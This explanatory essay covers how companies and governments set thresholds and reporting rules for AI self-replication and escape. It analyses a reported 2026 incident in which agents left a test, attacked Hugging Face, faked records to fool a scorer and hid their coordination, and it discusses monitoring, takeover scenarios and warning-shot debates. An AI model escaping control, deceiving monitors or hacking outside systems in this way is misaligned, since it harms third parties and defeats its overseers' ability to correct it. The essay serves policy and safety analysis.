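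Anthropic's checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached it, the company would do more testing and prepare faster, but would not automatically have to strengthen its safeguards. The binding thresholds for autonomy now concerned AI research, and the first was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. The company regarded general autonomy as a step toward larger dangers, such as AIs that greatly accelerate AI development or build their own successors.

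From April 2025, OpenAI would set thresholds only for abilities that it could measure and that could plausibly cause severe harm that was new and either sudden or impossible to undo. It defined "severe" as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI judged that biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement met these criteria, and listed replication among the abilities that might meet them later. Its highest level for self-improvement included a model that produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this had taken in 2024, and kept doing so for several months.

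There is a good case for the change. The Fudan experiments had shown by the end of 2024 that copying is easy compared with surviving, so models that nobody thought dangerous would have crossed a threshold set at mere copying. A model able to automate AI research could probably also manage the technical side of an escape, so for frontier models a research threshold is a fair substitute for a replication threshold. But a small model could spread well between ordinary computers without reaching any research threshold. The worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on a single chip, and its model was nowhere near able to replace a researcher.

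Google DeepMind's replacement is closer to the original worry. A model reaches its first level for "instrumental reasoning" when it is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its situation, that without further safeguards the company could no longer rule out the model undermining human control. One proposed safeguard is automatic monitoring of the model's written reasoning.

Anthropic still considered replication in its sabotage risk reports of 2025 and early 2026, which included self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment among the pathways by which a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from all these pathways together was low. Such an argument can take account of motives, monitoring and security as well as ability, but it sets no fixed point at which outsiders can tell Anthropic that it must stop.

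Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, is built around such arguments. It includes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and regular Risk Reports with outside review. It also moved the safety levels to an appendix and dropped Anthropic's promise to halt on its own if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while competitors carried on.

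Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. This version keeps the same structure, but Anthropic has repeatedly changed the thresholds. It revised the one for chemical and biological weapons in May, and its August Risk Report covers an updated threshold for automating AI research. Updates are sensible when the tests go out of date so fast, but a threshold only weakly constrains a company that can move it as its models get close.

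On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he writes that control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". A pause on general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training or using models internally, and the route to a takeover that Cotra considers most likely involves only internal use.

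### The scientists' red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their statement, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao signed, set out five red lines. The first was that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The other four concerned power-seeking, cyberattacks, deception and helping to build weapons.

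How close AI has come to the line depends on what "able to" means. If it means skill, open-weight models crossed the line when they copied themselves in the Fudan tests, since they would have had the same skill without permission. Pan and colleagues used this reading when they announced that a red line had been crossed. If "able to" means what a system can do in its actual surroundings, with working barriers around it, a model that knows how to copy itself but cannot reach its weights has not crossed the line. This second reading is more useful for a regulator but harder to check, because it requires inspecting the company's security as well as the model.

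More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on international red lines, and ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. One of the organisers' examples, taken from the Beijing statement, was a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

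### Rules already on the books

The European Union comes closest to naming escape in its rules. Under its AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025. They can meet these duties by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

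Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, which the Code defines as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Self-replication is one possible source of that risk. Signatories must also protect the weights from insiders, which include a model that tries to copy itself out.

The deadlines for a first report depend on what happened:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
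- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the self-exfiltration of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

A company would therefore have less time to report that its model had copied itself outside the company's systems than to report that the model had killed someone. The shorter deadline makes sense if reports are meant to let other people act, because an escaped copy may still be spreading.

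California took a narrower approach in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

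1. Someone or something gets at the model's weights without authorisation, or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This has to happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

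Only the last of these requires no injury or damage. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The largest developers must also regularly summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. A company that noticed an agent hiding inside it might first report the agent in one of these summaries.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which was broader than California's law, in June 2025. That version defined a reportable "safety incident" to include the "escape of the model weights" and a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request. An event counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as it was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act, which applies from 1 January 2027, largely uses California's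 definition of an incident but keeps a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours.

Congress could override both states' laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a part on governing frontier AI. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, described a bipartisan draft released that week that would also temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

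### A secret threshold in Washington

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Officials may not use this part of the order to require a licence, and the order does not require anyone to report incidents.

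Officials finished the voluntary scheme in the summer. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* reports that the scheme excludes open models, the ones a self-copying agent could run without stealing anything. The scheme selects models by their hacking skill, so a model could be very good at hiding or sustaining itself and still not be covered.

The government had meanwhile shown that it could take a model offline without a threshold for escape. On 12 June, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Coleman, Anthropic effectively had to disable them for customers worldwide, reportedly after Amazon showed officials a way around the safeguards. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models and could comply. They would not stop a copy on a server Anthropic didn't know about, and Anthropic's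 staff could still use the models while the controls were in place.

### Bills that would go further

The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) addresses loss of control much more directly. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. But the draft is dated 13 July, so its definitions were written before the public knew of any breakout.

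The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. These companies would have to be able to stop the model, cut off users and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which could be any of the following:

- a system sabotaging or interfering with a lawful shutdown
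- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- a system concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system getting access to its own weights without permission, even if it doesn't copy them or hurt anyone. TechTarget quoted a lawyer who considers the bill broader than some state AI safety laws, and it is most clearly broader in this respect.

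After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action, up to a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime or pay up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which investigators would need and a hasty shutdown could destroy. Because the order goes to the company responsible for the model, it would work against a breakout or a rogue deployment inside the company but not against a full escape.

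All four kinds of incident count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Without this exception, a developer would have to report every safety test that made a model misbehave, and might run fewer tests. In August, Lieu was still urging Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026).

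Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that would ban superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as a system that either outperforms people at most kinds of thinking or could work out and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would also have to stop work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new federal department had written rules.

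The important part of Casar and Sanders's proposed ban for current models is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". The ban would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) identifies two: the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

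*Reason* objects that the bill would outlaw systems for what they could do, not for any harm done, and notes that the sponsors say today's models have two of the traits. This is accurate about the bill's effect, but the sponsors would be unlikely to see it as a flaw, since they want to stop frontier development before harm occurs. The trait "deceive humans" is a more practical problem, because it describes most chatbots in some tests and so doesn't distinguish dangerous models from ordinary ones. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill carries penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases and is unlikely to pass Congress.

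The proposed AI Research and Threat Assessment Act would provide grants for federal research on how to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it, according to the Office of Rep. Sherman. The office describes no threshold that would oblige a company to act.

### The July incident under each rule

OpenAI's agents left their test environment, broke into Hugging Face and attacked OpenAI's own network. Nobody died, nobody is known to have been injured, and neither published account mentions copied weights. The table applies each definition to those facts, and then to a hypothetical case in which the agents also copied a model's weights to an outside server without hurting anyone. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, so the deadlines run from that day.

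| Rule and status in July 2026 | What happened | Variant with copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, in force for signatories | Probably a report by 25 July, with a doubt about unreleased models | A report within five days, with the same doubt |
| California's SB 53, in force | A report by 4 August only if the deception clause applies | The same |
| New York's RAISE Act as first passed, never in force in that form | Probably a report by 23 July | A report within 72 hours |
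| New York's RAISE Act as amended, in force from 2027 | As in California, but within 72 hours | The same |
| Executive Order 14409, in force | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI Kill Switch Act, proposed | A report by 4 August and possibly a shutdown order, unless the testing exception applies | The same, with a stronger case for an order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed that September | The model would already have been illegal | The same |
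| OpenAI's 2023 threshold, replaced in 2025 | Not clearly crossed | Crossed, so development would stop |

In Europe, the break-in is fairly clearly a serious cybersecurity breach, but the duty to report it may depend on the small minority of agents that used a released model. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing on models that a company has not yet put on the market, and nearly all the agents ran on the unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which became publicly available on 9 July, when the agents were already sharing notes. The Commission also had no power to fine AI companies under these rules until 2 August.

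California's first three categories don't apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. The agents faked entries in their records, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) emphasised their efforts to hide cheating and coordination. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply. But the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, which may not count as the developer's "monitoring", and OpenAI could argue that clumsy fakes in a hacking test did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. A cautious lawyer would probably advise reporting the incident, though a company could reasonably argue that it didn't have to.

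The variant shows the larger gap in California's law. A model could send its weights to a stranger's server, and the company would not have to report it unless somebody was physically hurt or the model had used a kind of deception the law covers. If a copy has got out, a warning would be most useful before anyone is hurt, though the legislators presumably wanted to avoid too many minor reports.

Under the Kill Switch Act, whether OpenAI would have to report the attack depends on whether it happened "outside" structured testing. The better reading is that it did, because the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were neither part of the test nor under OpenAI's control. But the attack began in a test, and OpenAI could argue that it remained part of one until staff ended the runs. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so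 a court might have to decide. The agents' first messages and first use of the internet, in May, would be easier to classify as outside testing because they happened during ordinary training. A company would therefore more clearly have to report them than the attack, even though they were less harmful.

A shutdown order would have come too late to help Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out a week before OpenAI knew they were its own. The order could still have covered the research model, which OpenAI was free to keep using after securing it.

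Executive Order 14409 would have required nothing in either case. The attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main federal hacking law requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack.

OpenAI went public on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so the law would have done little to speed up disclosure. It would have given officials a right to details that otherwise came out five weeks later, or not at all. The deadlines also allow long delays, because each one starts only when the company learns of the incident, determines that it occurred, or discovers it. Anthropic took about seven months to find its break-in of January 2026, so even a 72-hour rule would have allowed it to report in August. The rule would not have required a report from a company that never searched its records and so never found the incident.

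## What experts expected would cause alarm

Many of the rules in force in 2026 apply only after someone has been hurt, and the rest depend on a company reporting what it has found. Whether anyone does more than the rules require depends on how alarmed people are. By 2026, researchers had argued for nearly a decade about what would alarm people, and many of those most worried about AI expected that even a clear warning would not be enough.

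### Smoke without an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known prediction in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The essay is about signs that AGI is near, not AI escaping, but people have since applied its argument to all kinds of AI warnings.

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, so they all looked calm to one another.

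Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm's main purpose is to let everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, which is usually false. He predicted that AI would produce plenty of warning signs, but "no unmistakable sign" that everyone agreed on until AGI actually existed.

One of his reasons was that even leading experts often can't tell how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but the brothers flew two years later. Another was that people can always explain an achievement away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many concluded that chess was easier than they had thought.

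Events have mostly fitted the prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* suggests that a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that general reasoning would soon follow. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and no such agreement followed. But the prediction is very hard to refute, since somebody will always disagree, and governments act on much less than unanimity. One early reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they practised leaving the building at school. If so, practising a response beforehand might make up for an ambiguous signal.

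### An AI caught trying to escape

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, described a hypothetical escape attempt in an August 2024 post, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* In his scenario, AI agents already do most of a company's research, and staff catch one setting up copies of its model without the usual safety measures so that the copies can plan an escape in private.

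Shlegeris expected the company to shut that model down immediately. But another model trained in the same way would probably try the same thing, so the harder decision was whether to stop using such models altogether. A company far ahead of its rivals could stop and study the problem. One with close rivals would expect them to do the same dangerous thing a few months later, so it would have to persuade them and governments to stop too. Shlegeris doubted it could, because sceptics would dismiss the attempt as a single strange case, and by then people would have been watching AIs do strange things for years.

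The company in *AI 2027* faces a similar choice. It keeps using its suspect model in one ending and stops in the other, so *AI 2027* evidently treats both decisions as plausible.

A participant in the online discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* was more hopeful, and thought that catching a model subverting security measures would be an adequate warning if only an attempted escape could explain its behavior. A more ambiguous case would probably not be enough. This participant and Shlegeris therefore disagree mostly about whether a real case could ever be clear enough to rule out innocent explanations.

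### The case that incidents bring rules

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that COVID-19 was a warning to governments about biological risks, and that their response still fell far short of what was needed. A reader replied that COVID was only one example, and that governments might have done better in other cases, such as when they banned biological weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

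The pseudonymous writer lc had already rejected the comparison with COVID a few months earlier. lc's post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, predicted that this would happen if a laboratory caused a major disaster. In a similar online debate, one commenter offered to bet on a more precise prediction. If AI unambiguously caused at least a million graphic deaths in or near the developed world, the commenter saw a greater than 75% chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would stop for at least a month, and a greater than 50% chance that it would stop for at least a year.

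*Preparing for a warning shot* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he would support much stronger regulation if there were clearer evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

Nuclear power offers evidence for both sides. *When have warning shots led to international…*, an essay in the newsletter The Option Space, compares several past crises. In 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people fled, and American regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. The accident produced no treaty because the harm stayed inside one country. In 1986, fallout from Chernobyl crossed Europe, and governments adopted two binding conventions within five months. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

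The essay concludes that international agreements are more likely if an institution already exists to negotiate them, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align and a solution is ready. These conditions come from a handful of cases that people in AI governance often cite, so they are a reasonable guide but untested. Three Mile Island best supports lc's view, because a frightening accident there held back a whole industry without killing anyone. But it also held back the safer reactors that might have replaced the old ones.

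### The Morris worm and the first emergency team

The Morris worm of November 1988 is in some ways a closer precedent, because it was a program that copied itself across a network faster than its author had intended. By a rough estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 or so computers then on the internet. It slowed them down but destroyed no files, and most of the disruption ended within days.

Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had paid for the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The team gave experts someone to call in an emergency. During the outbreak, they had struggled to share their fixes, partly because many sites had disconnected from the network they normally used to communicate.

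The worm shows that an incident without casualties can produce a lasting institution. But this was easy because the people affected were mostly the experts who would use the new team, investigators soon identified the worm's author, and the team was cheap and threatened nobody's business. Pausing AI development would cost companies enormous sums, so the worm is a much better precedent for a reporting centre than for a pause.

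### What would change forecasters' minds

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them spend eight weeks trying to work out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Half of the participants were "concerned" experts suggested by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism movement. The other half were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

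At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started to pay to AI risk after GPT-4's release, so the debate doesn't explain all of this small change.

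The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change their estimates the most. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question on its value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to change one person's estimate, and its value of discrimination, which is how much the answer is expected to change the gap between two people's estimates.

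One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could replicate autonomously, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

Learning the answer to a question can narrow the gap between two people's forecasts on average only if they disagree about what the answer will be. In an example with invented numbers, a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 50% chance that evaluators will find the ability. She would move to 30% if they found it and 20% if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 1% and the chance of the finding at 10%, and he would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. Their gap of 24 points would become 24.5 with the finding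 and 19.5 without it. If the true chance of the finding is 30%, midway between their guesses, the gap would average 21 points. It narrows in this example because the concerned forecaster lowers her estimate when evaluators don't find the ability, while finding it slightly widens the gap.

A 5% narrowing doesn't measure how much a positive finding would alarm the sceptics. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. They ranked demonstrations of harmful power-seeking among their most important questions, whereas the concerned group's top questions were mostly about alignment research. Evidence that reassures or alarms one group may therefore have little effect on the other.

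Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This resembles the smoke-filled room experiment, but the researchers thought participants were more likely to be trusting that their peers had learned something new than following the crowd.

The study measured beliefs about extinction, and it takes much less to persuade someone to support a new rule than to convince them that extinction is likely. One sceptic said the right policy would be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. People can agree on AI policy while disagreeing enormously about the risk, so an incident could change policy without changing many forecasts.

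### Who did this?

In the scenario for RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise, people had already died when play began, so nobody needed convincing that there was an emergency. RAND ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the rest were analysts. In each two-hour session, they played the US president's senior national security advisers.

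In the first half, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players did not know who was responsible, and every group spent time trying to work it out. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work closely with China immediately to lock down networks, which would be hard to do while mobilising against it.

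The players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They were also more willing to take aggressive and disruptive steps when they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming.

In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals. All four groups now called for international cooperation, including with China, and wished a private channel for it already existed. Two groups also discussed what the public should do. Some players thought civilians should perhaps destroy dangerous machines themselves, but others feared this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

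The exercise shows that officials who are unsure who is responsible could direct their alarm at the wrong target and risk a war. It can't show how they would respond to a quiet escape that hurt nobody. The organisers told the players who was responsible after a week, but real officials might have to wait longer. OpenAI took more than a week to recognise its own agents in July 2026, with far better access to the evidence than any government would have had.

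### What the predictions have in common

Few of the predictions came with a clear test. The table gives each one in a form that events could contradict.

| Prediction | Event | Expected reaction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Any sign short of AGI itself | No general agreement that it is time to act | Most researchers and governments agree that AGI is near, and act on it |
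| lc, 2022 | A laboratory causes a major disaster | Substantial limits on AI research | Research continues much as before |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024 | Evaluators do or don't find, by 2030, that an AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | Sceptical and concerned forecasters end up about 5% closer | The same people's estimates converge much more, or move apart |
| Shlegeris, 2024 | A company with close rivals catches its AI trying to escape | It withdraws that model but has trouble getting the industry to stop | The company and its rivals all stop using similar models |

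None of these predictions describes an AI that breaks into another company to cheat on a test and hurts nobody. Shlegeris's case is the closest, but his agent was clearly planning to escape. The predictions are more useful for showing what experts thought alarm would depend on.

Most of these experts expect alarm to depend heavily on visible harm. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes a definition under which only a global catastrophe counts as a "warning shot". It calls anything that merely increases concern a "warning sign". *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay from 2026, compares two cyberattacks that involved no AI agents. In 2015, attackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, which shut its pipeline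 as a precaution. That attack was less sophisticated, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. A stolen copy of a model running on a rented server would at first cause no such disruption.

People also need to know that an AI was responsible, and RAND's players needed to know whose AI it was. The origin of an AI-designed disease might never be settled, but an escaped model could be identified from its weights or its developer's records. The developer would hold most of that evidence, though.

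Intent determines whether people see a malfunction or an adversary. RAND's players wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Shlegeris and his more hopeful counterpart both thought innocent explanations would weaken a warning.

Repeated incidents could either increase or reduce alarm. Several similar cases would be harder to dismiss as a fluke, which was one of Shlegeris's worries about catching an AI only once. But *Warning shots for AI existential risk* warns that people get used to dangers that grow gradually, as they have with armed drones. Repeated incidents would probably cause more alarm if they came close together and became noticeably worse.

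Even a frightening incident might not lead to restraint. The same essay points out that an AI cyberattack is also an argument for buying more AI to defend against the next one. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI clumsy enough to cause a containable disaster would be far from superintelligent. People could then fix the problem with that kind of AI and conclude nothing about more capable ones. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an event mainly warns people who have already thought about what it would mean.

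### Whether the next warning will be as clear

After investigating the July breakout, Cotra called it a major warning shot in August 2026, but she wasn't sure there would be another as clear before it was too late. Six months earlier, the known cheating had typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. She felt that July was more than halfway from that to an AI takeover. Another jump of the same size in agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead them to try very hard to keep a hidden group running inside the company.

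Cotra expected later groups to be better than the July agents at hiding what they had done, and she worried that companies might cover up the problem without solving it.

Some readers objected to the comparison with a takeover. One listed ways AI might seize power, from biological weapons to a sudden robot coup, and thought most would be impossible within six months. Another replied that Cotra was predicting only the first step in that time, a hidden group. Cotra expanded her post on 30 August to explain the later steps. "Halfway" was her impression of how far agents' behaviour had moved, not a measurement of how much time is left.

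Another reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other. This is a fair criticism of the July tests, but agents that need connections for their ordinary work can't be isolated this way. A third reader thought "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, since an agent trying very hard to finish a task may find it useful to hide information or influence whoever judges the result. That could well be true, but investigators would have just as much trouble finding what the agent had hidden, so it gives little reason to expect a clearer warning.

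Cotra's doubt is strongest for a group of agents that stays inside an AI company. The group could grow without hurting anyone, and the company would hold nearly all the evidence of who was responsible and what they intended. An incident that reaches another organisation's systems, as one did in July, at least gives someone outside the company a reason to speak up.

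## How the public, companies and governments reacted in 2026

OpenAI disclosed the breakout on 21 July 2026, which partly tested these predictions. Nobody was hurt and no copied weights were found, so the reaction over the following months gives a rough idea of how much alarm a breakout causes when the agents don't replicate.

It led AI companies to make expensive changes and prompted much discussion elsewhere. By early December it had not led to a new federal law in the United States, and the clearest comparison of polls from before and after July shows almost no change in public opinion.

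### Warning shot or sales pitch

Two days after the disclosure, Nate Soares told the Associated Press that people should take the attack as "a warning shot to not make them smarter". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was much calmer in the same article, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). He said that people have launched cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the skills that let a model attack also help it defend. He also noted that OpenAI needed to raise money, and that its investors take talk of dangerous models as a sign that the models are powerful.

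OpenAI's next steps are better evidence that people there were alarmed than any statement that its models are dangerous, because the steps required some sacrifice and such statements require little.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped all work on its research computers in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let projects resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes both steps. When it was published on 18 August, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and many projects had not resumed. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work,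 said it was "very far from everything running back to normal", as quoted by Forkast.

The pause was only partial. OpenAI did not announce a halt to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that smaller training runs and tests were continuing.

The attack was one of two reasons for OpenAI's pause. The other was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy. We therefore can't tell how long OpenAI would have paused for the attack alone. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. The delay to Astra was short. By October, according to AFP, an engineer had used GPT-6 Astra to decode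 a letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power those models use. The monitoring may matter more than a two-week pause because OpenAI has to pay for it every day rather than once, and a rival could save money by skipping it.

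OpenAI's second pause began on about 25 September, after a much milder incident. An agent in a training run had got around OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the agent's limited internet access to a configuration error.

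Hours before the pause, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. At the Department of Education, agents found keys meant for software developers and used them to collect data that turned out to be public. Agents also took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the education department's site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

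Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event the company had seen. Yet the second pause lasted about four weeks instead of two, and covered testing and tool use as well as training. OpenAI seems to have become quicker to stop after a summer of incidents, though its models had also become more capable, which would justify more caution. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

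OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with tighter security and no internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. That could include the large run that had been on hold since the summer, but the description is too broad to be sure.

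### Anthropic's restrictions

Anthropic responded mainly to its own incidents. On 9 October, in the announcement that described the false tip to the Philadelphia police, it said it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Most of its known incidents happened because people had left a connection open, and the suspension addresses that cause. But a company that tests agents only offline will learn less about how they behave online, where customers use them.

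Anthropic then paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. Like OpenAI's measures, the pause was voluntary, and Anthropic can end it at any time. In September, Fortune (2026) had reported that both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents, but that both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

### A letter from inside the companies

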